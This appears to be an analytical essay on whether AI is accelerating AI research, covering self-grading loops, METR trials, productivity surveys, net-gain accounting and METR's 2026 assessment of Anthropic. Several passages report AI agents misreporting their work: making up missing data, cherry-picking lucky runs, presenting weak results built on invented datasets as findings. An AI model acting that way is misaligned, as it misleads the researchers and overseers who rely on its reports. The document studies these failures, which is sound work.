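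A self-confirming loop arises when the model that produces an answer also grades it. If a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and an independent judge misses 10% of those errors, only 1% of the answers are undetected errors. If the judge is the same model and shares all its misconceptions, it misses every error, so the figure stays at 10%, and training on the approved answers makes the model more confident in them. One study in the survey found that rewards based on a model's confidence especially favour the errors the model is most sure about.

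In another experiment in the survey, models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers ten times. New information per revision fell by 55% as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. A single check against an outside source in the third round restarted their progress. Zhang and colleagues likewise find that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly, and that even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on external benchmarks to keep improving.

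Training can also fail through loss of diversity, even when the grading is correct. A model that writes its own practice problems may settle on a narrow type that earns a reliable reward, and then learn little more from them. A model that trains repeatedly on its own text loses the rare cases first. Adding real data slows or prevents this, but according to the survey, nobody has established how much is enough. The survey also describes a study in which a model's coding performance rose and then collapsed during the same training run, sometimes almost to zero, even though the tests used for the reward were accurate.

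One response is to improve the judge along with the model. Some systems train their own verifiers, and one successor to the Gödel machine lets agents and evaluators evolve together. A better judge could catch errors that a fixed one would miss, but someone or something still has to establish that the new judge is better. The survey predicts that the next two years of experiments will show whether this approach removes the circularity or only moves it up a level.

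### Why automated searches slow down

An agent with a perfect test can still run out of improvements to find. Cunningham and Shetty, both at METR, compare it to a robot picking apples. The robot is cheap and quick but can only reach the lower branches, whereas people can reach the whole tree. Let *λ* be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. If a laboratory spends *h* on people and *a* on agents, the share of improvements it has not yet found is

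*λe*^(−*ph* − *qa*) + (1 − *λ*)*e*^(−*ph*)

Here *p* and *q* are the rates, per thousand dollars spent, at which people and agents find improvements. The first term covers improvements that either can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. In this example, the agent can find 40% of improvements, at a tenth of what it costs people to find them (*p* = 0.1 and *q* = 1).

| Budget | Found by people alone | Found by the agent alone |
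|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 25% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 40% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| $20,000 | 86% | 40% |

The agent is far ahead at first, but people overtake it once spending reaches about $5,100. A laboratory that could use both should spend its first $1,800 on the agent and everything after that on people. Running the agent a second time would achieve almost nothing, because the first run has already found the easy improvements. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) gives a reason to expect this pattern. Agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all.

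In this model, each new generation of agents brings a one-time jump in progress, and then progress stalls until the next generation can reach higher. Cunningham and Shetty say that overall progress may still look smooth, because new models arrive often and human discoveries open up further work for agents. They also derive a condition for recursion. Progress sustains itself without further human effort only if *fβ* is greater than 1, where *β* is how much each additional improvement raises the next agent's reach and *f* is the density of improvements just above its current reach. Because *f* varies with height, a loop could start on a part of the tree where improvements are dense and stop higher up, where they are sparse.

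In July 2026, METR turned the point where the two curves cross into a measure. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. METR estimated it for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible. Over two years, contributors had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR put the cost of a further 1% improvement at about $2,500 in human labour, based on interviews and an AI judge's estimates of the work involved.

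METR then gave agents up to $10,000 each, including computing costs. People would have been expected to gain about 4% for that money. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, with expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The older models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR reran their solutions. These models had selected lucky runs, as in the example of 100 useless changes.

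Some of the real gains were also of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected brittle changes, such as stopping the training as soon as it reached the target. Most of the rest was tuning of settings, which he thought would do little to help other models.

The dollar figures are very uncertain. If a 1% improvement costs people $10,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. The agents also ran many experiments inefficiently, though METR doubts that cheaper ones would have raised the final gain much. Both estimates concern agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either.

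The NanoGPT record suggests that harder ideas tend to bring larger gains. Cunningham and Shetty point to Muon, a new training algorithm that a person developed for the contest. It cut training time by 21% and was later used to train models thousands of times larger. Two contributions from AI systems, which used faster library calls and combined two GPU operations, gained about 1.2% and 0.9%. But easy ideas can occasionally bring large gains too. An automated method made one kernel for AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human version, using a strategy that the task's creators considered similar to people's but better executed.

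Cunningham and Shetty give only a rough estimate of what the agents of March 2026 could do. One passage says they could do the equivalent of about a week of professional work on well-studied problems, and another says around a month. Both estimates apply to optimisation problems with a clear score.

### Running out of ideas or stopping too soon

Progress also stalled in several experiments with longer runs, partly because of how the agents worked. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test based on real AI research tasks, gains came early and usually levelled off after about nine hours. The agents then put more of their effort into retries, debugging and repeating similar experiments, and they increasingly lost track of what they had done. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) tested agents that improve training data. On one set of tasks, they spent between $24 and $97 after reaching their best score without beating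 it.

Other agents gave up while they still had resources. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents used less than half their budget for calls to AI models. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its automated reviewer rejected the paper again. Another ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed its approach after that, although it had 110 hours left.

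A laboratory can fix some of this without a better model. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) found that agents at first improve faster than a method that generates many separate attempts, but fall behind it as their sessions get longer. Several short sessions can therefore achieve more than one long session on the same budget. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) changed which results a post-training system used to choose its next experiment. With the same starting data and recipe, this raised the average score from 66.4 to 73.7.

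In the apple-picking model, such changes let the same robot find more of the apples already within its reach. A search may therefore stop improving because the easy ideas have run out, or because its agents lost track of earlier attempts and settled on a solution too early. A stronger model is needed only in the first case. Laboratories can tell the two cases apart by starting fresh agents from the best existing solution, as long as they check that each new gain isn't noise.

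### How testable AI research is

An optimist can reply that AI research is unusually easy to test. A drug researcher may wait years for the result of a trial, but an AI researcher can quickly see whether a new way of training a small model reaches the target sooner. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, so METR could run promising solutions more than 40 times each. Researchers can also restore an old version of a program exactly and hide the final test from the agents. On this view, the 36% in the earlier example is much too pessimistic, because a laboratory would catch most flaws long before the twentieth change.

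This reply works well for kernels, schedulers and small training runs, where checking takes little time or compute. According to the survey, automated discovery is strongest where a program scores the results, and it has already outperformed human experts there. Checking also lets a laboratory accept a low rate of good proposals, as long as the test is accurate and generating more proposals takes few resources.

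Testing gets harder as models get bigger. Shi and colleagues estimate very roughly that one experiment costs a thousand times as much for their 30-billion-weight model as for a model the size of GPT-2. Each repeat was a full training run, so they could not cheaply average away the noise. For similar reasons, Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to have more trouble with pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, than with prompts and tools. An improvement to a prompt shows up within minutes, but a change to pre-training may look good in small runs and fail at full scale.

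Even an accurate score can measure the wrong thing. A model can improve on every coding test while becoming less honest about failed experiments, which the tests would not reveal. One benchmark in the survey put seven leading models in situations where the only correct response was to admit failure. They acted improperly in 34% of cases. When the data for a task was missing, all seven made some up, though some disclosed it. An AI that does research and has this habit could pass an automatic check and still mislead whoever used its results to plan the next model.

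Research judgement is harder still to score. In one comparison, an automatic reviewer that read only the text rated the best AI agent's papers level with the average human submission to a leading conference. Reviewers who also examined the code and data, and people who checked the reviews, found this too favourable. In another benchmark, twelve frontier models judged 1,099 research proposals whose soundness human reviewers had already rated, and all of the models were too optimistic.

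Better judges might correct that optimism, because they can be trained and tested against human ratings. Choosing which questions to ask is harder, since a sound proposal may still not be worth the compute. According to the survey, a loop can have reliable tests, varied ideas and steady gains while pursuing a goal that no longer matters. The next model may already have inherited that goal by the time a laboratory notices.

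## From faster work to net gain in research

An AI agent can work very fast and still leave a laboratory no better off, because somebody has to instruct it, check its results, repair its mistakes and pay for its computing. Net gain is the increase in the laboratory's ability to make further improvements that remains after those costs:

Net gain = value of output added − review − rework − failed attempts − compute

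Adding these up requires a common unit, such as an hour of a researcher's time. Suppose a team of ten works 400 hours a week, and its agents complete work that would have taken people another 100 hours.

| Entry | Researcher-hours a week |
|---|---|
| Time people would have needed for the agents' work | 100 |
| Discount for work that was not worth that much time | −30 |
| Instructing the agents and reviewing their results | −25 |
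| Rework | −10 |
| Failed attempts | −10 |
| Compute, valued at the research it could otherwise have supported | −10 |
| Net gain | 15 |

The agents seem to have raised the team's output by 25%, but the net gain is below 4%. If instruction and review took 40 hours instead of 25, the team would gain nothing.

Better models can improve several entries at once. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by Claude, rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. If attempts succeed independently, the average number of failures per success fell from about 2.8 to 0.3.

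Faster coding speeds up AI research only if somebody merges the code into the laboratory's shared codebase and uses it in an experiment, and the experiment produces a finding that holds up. The gain can shrink at each of these stages, and most published measurements cover only the coding. Research also depends on compute, which faster coding does not supply.

### Trials of time saved

The best-known trial tested AI tools from early 2025, which are now outdated. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to list tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each of the 246 tasks, the researchers randomly chose whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it, although they had expected it to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards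 believed it had cut it by 20%.

The programmers listed the tasks before the coin toss so that writing longer code or splitting one job into several could not improve the result for AI. Their working time included any corrections they made after a colleague's review, but the trial did not count the colleague's time or the cost of the AI itself.

The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had high standards, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years. Becker and colleagues warn that their result does not show that AI is useless in other settings or that later models would fail in this one. The programmers' mistaken beliefs are the more lasting lesson, because many later estimates of uplift also rely on asking people.

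METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial now needed an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. If AI speeds up only a third of a developer's tasks and she withholds those, the trial will show no saving. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not easily say how long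 each task had taken.

### Surveys and transcripts

Asking people avoids these problems but brings back the one that Becker and colleagues found. In its survey, METR asked 349 technical workers about the value of their work in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what they could have produced without AI. The median answer for speed was 3 times. Low-value work, like that behind the 30-hour discount above, probably explains some of the difference.

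Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3-fold. At about that time, Becker and colleagues' programmers were working more slowly with AI but believed they were working faster. The two groups were different people, so this does not prove that the survey is wrong, but there are other reasons to doubt it. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

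Records of what people did with AI depend less on memory. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to examine 5,305 coding sessions by seven METR staff. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, excluding failed attempts and time spent setting up agents. Across the seven staff, the estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times the time each person spent.

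METR treats these factors as a soft upper limit on uplift, partly because people would not have done all of the work by hand. In a small sample from one person, work that the person would otherwise have skipped made up about 47% of the estimated time. The sessions also cover only part of the working day. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same output would have taken 20 hours, so she is 2.5 times as productive. But this assumes she wanted 16 hours' worth of code. If coding took half her day before AI and she still needs the same mixture of code and meetings, she is only 1.6 times as productive, by Amdahl's law.

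Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower but finds the general claim plausible.

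Taken literally, a fourfold gain in productivity is very large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the company would have to value its AI as highly as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. Anthropic's earlier staff surveys were even weaker evidence. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that its survey provided little evidence because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate estimates from staff. METR still agreed with the report that the model posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but relied on other evidence.

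### From code written to code merged

Code that works may still be unsuitable for the project that needs it. One of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, reports on recent agents' solutions to SWE-bench problems that passed the automated tests. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. An agent might have repaired some after feedback, but the extra review and rework would also have to be counted.

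Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its engineers merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity instead of quality.

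Some of the additional code was for work that would not otherwise have happened. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic had not thought them worth four years of someone's time.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company for longer than any of the trials, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged.

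The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other methods gave smaller estimates. Most of the gain came gradually as developers used the tools more.

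The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. If AI-written code caused the additional bugs, those fixes are rework, but a count of pull requests still includes them as output. He and colleagues could not tell how many of the fixes were rework.

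Much of the extra work fell to reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each had about twice as many to handle. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total had tripled, the number without a reviewer's comment roughly quadrupled. Automated review took over much of the work. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it does not rule out unnoticed defects or code that had become harder to maintain.

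Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. The monthly spending is still small next to a software developer's salary, so reviewers' attention was probably scarcer than money. Anthropic also found that human code review had become a bottleneck. It now has Claude check every proposed change, and estimates that doing so earlier would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

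He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company encouraged AI use and set no spending limits. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones it was 12% and not statistically significant. This fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in mature projects. A frontier laboratory has newer code than most companies, so it may gain more than a typical software firm, but He and colleagues did not study research.

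### From experiments to findings that hold

A laboratory that produces more code can prepare more experiments, but it still needs compute to run them and people to decide which are worth running. Anthropic describes an explosion of new ideas, tools and simulations among its staff, far more than it can pursue. Much of this work may therefore never contribute to a finding.

Agents can produce impressive findings when the problem has a score. In April 2026, Anthropic published results from a project in which Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in compute. But people had chosen the problem and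 the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so a laboratory calculating its net gain would have to subtract the cost of testing whether such results transfer.

Agents have done much worse on research questions without a score. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to AI models and additional credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Agents can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

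The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, but dismissed them on the basis of small datasets, some of which the agents had made up. They presented these weak negative results as findings. Their automated reviewers flagged many of the problems, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A run with another model on one of the questions failed in similar ways.

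Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A researcher working with the agent could also have stopped it from abandoning a good idea too early, and might have reused its code. But as a test of delegating whole projects, the result is close to the worst possible, because the agent did a large amount of engineering and took up the experts' time without producing a finding they would accept.

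Other evidence from Anthropic suggests that models are getting better at the decisions involved. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what to do next. A judge that knew how each session had ended preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a researcher who always followed the newer model would do better on only 42% of decisions, so to benefit she would have to know when to follow it.

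### From one researcher to the whole laboratory

Kwa tried to work out how much eight times as much code would increase research output. In the simplest version of his model, a researcher's output is the product of her code and her other work, each raised to the power of the share of time it took before AI. If coding took half her time and AI helps with nothing else, her output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

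This estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time to other tasks as coding gets faster, so producing eight times as much code would require AI to make coding extremely fast. That would free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller increase in speed would explain the eightfold rise. Kwa finds that the estimated factor stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions.

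The value of the additional lines matters more. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, programmers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though this figure is very uncertain. AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The table applies these discounts in turn. Its last row uses a formula that Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

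| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer | 8 |
| The same, allowing for longer code | 4.4 |
| One researcher's output, with less help on important code | 1.8–2.1 |
| Research as a whole, with the same compute | 1.4–1.5 |

Kwa himself is more optimistic. He thinks a researcher's uplift from coding agents is probably about 2.5, which gives about 1.7 for research as a whole under the formula, and he expects AI to help with other tasks too. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusions. He assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, although some may write more code because working with agents is fun.

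Applied to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, the same formula gives 2.1 for research as a whole. In April 2026, however, the company said that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. Either the staff overestimated their gain, or research depends even more on compute than the formula assumes. (The fourfold gain is also the basis for the estimate of about 9% more research effort per ECI point, which was already below the level that self-sustaining acceleration requires.)

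### Who does the work, and at what cost

AI's share of the work doesn't show how much faster the work is going unless we also know the total output. If a team used to write 100 lines of code a day and AI now writes 80 of them, AI's share is 80% but output is the same. If people still write 100 lines and AI adds 400, AI's share is also 80%, but output is five times as high. Redwood Research argues that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value.

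Shares can still be useful for measuring automation because they show how much of a laboratory's work would stop if its models failed, and how much of it people may no longer understand. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the extent of automation and its effects. Those for extent include the number of researchers, the role of AI in major decisions and the actions that AI systems may take without approval. Several of the other metrics would provide information missing from the net-gain account.

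| Part of the account | What a laboratory would measure |
|---|---|
| Output added | The yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance |
| Review | How researchers divide their time, using tracking software |
| Rework and hidden errors | The share of AI-generated work with defects, at each level of oversight |
| Compute | How much goes to running AI internally and how much to other uses |

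Counting defects separately for each level of oversight is especially useful. Suppose 2% of AI-written changes have serious defects after careful human review, and 6% after automated review alone. The laboratory can then compare the harm from the additional defects with the hours saved by skipping human review. Chan and colleagues think the metrics work best in combination, and suggest that companies could report the commercially sensitive ones to governments in confidence.

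They also propose tracking compute spending as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development. A rising percentage could mean that AI is replacing researchers or that the laboratory is buying chips for a larger training run, so interpreting it also requires the breakdown of compute use.

One such measure is the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run AI coders, which the company reported grew 100-fold in six months. The growth rate alone does not determine how large the share became. Because it cannot exceed 100%, the share must have started at 1% or less, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

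The increase suggests that the coders are valuable, because OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments or training and presumably expected more from the coders. It is weaker evidence if staff can use AI without paying for it from their own budgets, or if managers set targets for using it. The increase also leaves fewer chips for experiments, which reduces the speedup. In Kwa's simplest estimate, a researcher's uplift of 2.83 makes research as a whole 1.77 times faster. If the coders take a fifth of the compute away from experiments, that factor falls to about 1.6, and if they take half, it falls to 1.3. At about 72%, the laboratory would be no faster than without the coders.

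### An experiment that would measure net gain

A laboratory could avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial by comparing two models instead of AI with no AI. It would randomly assign research teams either its newest model or one from a year earlier for three months. Few researchers would object as strongly to an older model as to having none. The comparison is also more directly relevant to recursion, which depends on how much each new model adds.

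Assigning whole teams lets researchers run several agents at once, which METR's trials made difficult. It also puts code reviewers in the same group as the people who submit code. Every team would have the same number of people and the same amount of compute, which it could divide between agents and experiments as it liked. Time spent on review, rework and failed attempts would leave less for research, and compute used by agents would leave less for experiments. The final result would already reflect these losses, so nobody would have to value them separately.

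The laboratory would choose the measure of success before the experiment started, such as the compute needed to train a model to a given capability level. At the end, people who did not know which model each team had used would add each team's changes to the laboratory's current training method and test the result in several larger runs. This would filter out lucky results and improvements that did not work with the current method. For questions without a score, the laboratory could add shadow evaluations. Records of working time would show where gains had disappeared, and another check six months later would catch some defects that reviewers had missed.

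The more similar the models are, the more teams the experiment needs. Suppose the results of teams with the same model typically differ by about 40%, and the newer model scores one ECI point higher. The laboratory would need more than 100 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain of about 15% that self-sustaining acceleration requires. If the models were four points apart, about eight teams per group would be enough to detect that gain per point. Distinguishing it from the 9% estimate would take more than 50 per group, because the difference is much smaller.

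Few laboratories could spare that many teams. Each team could instead use both models in turn, which would cancel out lasting differences between teams. But teams that started with the newer model would keep the code and ideas it helped them produce, so every team would have to start the second period on a new problem from a common codebase. Competition is the larger obstacle, because the laboratory would withhold its best model from half of its researchers for months while its rivals used theirs everywhere.

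## Evidence that AI progress has accelerated

Without such an experiment, outsiders can only ask whether progress has sped up and then argue about the cause. METR examined both questions at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its report of 5 November concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, probably in large part because of AI. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

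### What METR measured

Anthropic gave METR its records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, merged code and spending on AI agents, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out some topics for the same reason.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). AECI includes internal as well as public benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the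 previous two. If AECI is logarithmic like the ECI, the steeper rise in scores is an acceleration in the economists' sense, not just exponential growth.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that nobody outside the company could use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

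The estimated acceleration also depends on where one places the break between the slower and faster periods. In Anthropic's estimates from April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, placing the break at Claude Opus 4.5 gives an increase in growth from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of about 1.9. Placing it at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, gives an increase from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The larger factor reflects little more than one big jump between two models. METR had a year of scores after its break, so a single unusual release affects its estimate much less.

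A confidence interval accounts for scatter in the scores but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing, so METR's overall judgement is less precise than its interval. It thinks Anthropic is "likely" improving its models at around twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. Its staff disagreed among themselves, and were even less sure about broader tasks that are hard to specify.

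METR says its estimate could be too high or too low. It may be too high because AECI focuses on tasks whose results are easy to verify, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the normal rate for that period would have been 25% higher, for example, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. The estimate may be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and because AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

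The acceleration is also smaller, at about 1.4, when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, which would make it improve faster than the field even if the field's pace were constant. Another possible reason is that METR had seen unreleased models from Anthropic but, in this assessment, from no other company. I think the lower figure better describes the field as a whole, and the higher one better describes progress inside Anthropic.

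### How much of the increase came from AI

METR is "confident" that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. AI companies were spending more every year, but training compute was growing at the same rate as before, so its growth can't explain why progress sped up.

If compute's contribution stayed the same, a near-doubling of the total pace means that the contribution from everything else more than doubled. Suppose that growing compute accounted for half of Anthropic's earlier pace and everything else (better algorithms, data and engineering) for the other half. Call the earlier pace 1. If compute still contributes 0.5 and the total is now 1.9, the rest must have risen from 0.5 to 1.4, a 2.8-fold increase. METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely because progress depends heavily on compute and ideas become harder to find, so the other inputs would have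 to grow enormously to double the total.

AI is the obvious candidate for the input that grew. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers this number very uncertain. In the example, AI would then supply 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic without AI would be progressing at 1.18 times its earlier pace. AI would therefore have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6, well below the headline figure of 1.9.

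The 80% figure is for October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew over time. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR's statement about training compute does not address another version of the spending objection. A laboratory may get more help from AI because its models are better or just because it has more chips to run them on. Only the help that comes from better models is evidence of recursive amplification, because chips are an outside input. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary customers do. METR saw figures for Anthropic's spending on AI agents, but the public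 cannot use them to work out how much of the 80% comes from better models and how much from running more copies.

### Bottlenecks

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within the next 12 months, and found no significant limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. It said it had low confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The material Anthropic removed included the analysis behind the finding.

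If the finding is right, it counts against a strict version of the compute argument, in which extra research labour is already nearly useless without extra experiments. It counts less against milder versions, in which extra labour helps a lot at first and less later, because Anthropic could make rapid progress for a year while approaching that limit. Anthropic's compute also grew throughout the period, so METR did not observe what happens when a laboratory adds AI labour to a fixed stock of chips.

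METR concludes that there is a significant risk of further acceleration. This is reasonable for a safety assessment, which is meant to help people prepare for what might happen. But a forecast that Anthropic will accelerate further needs more support than the absence of visible obstacles.

### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its own findings depended on that information, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

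Critics object that nobody else can check conclusions of such importance. METR largely concedes this, acknowledging that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also concedes the point, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

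Some readers have treated the redacted evidence as stronger than the published evidence. thezvi takes METR to be implying that the index scores are only the part of its case it was allowed to publish, and he wants Congress to obtain the full report. He may be right, since METR's staff changed their minds after seeing the private data. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it, so the redacted pages could contain reasons for doubt as well as alarm.

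METR also has ties to Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR lives on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that the companies it works with give it free access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, and investors might well welcome news of rapid progress. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for an industry slowdown, so a report that his company had doubled its pace was awkward for him. I see no sign that these interests distorted the measurement, but they are a good reason for a second group to repeat it.

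### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had been publishing more cautious assessments throughout the year. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the weak staff survey and objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

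In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company seemed less confident in that rating than before, because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests.

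METR also reviewed this report, in an entry in its *Updates* dated 5 November, the same date as the larger assessment. After reading a private version of the risk report and other internal data, METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The two organisations disagree less than they appear to, because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared it with the pace before October 2025. With METR's central figures, as in the example above, progress in October was 1.9 times as fast as before and about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic's statement that AI had not doubled its pace could therefore have been true, even two months later, but it could also have misled readers about how quickly the company's models were improving.

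As of September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7 times. A doubling driven by AI would cross the company's policy threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

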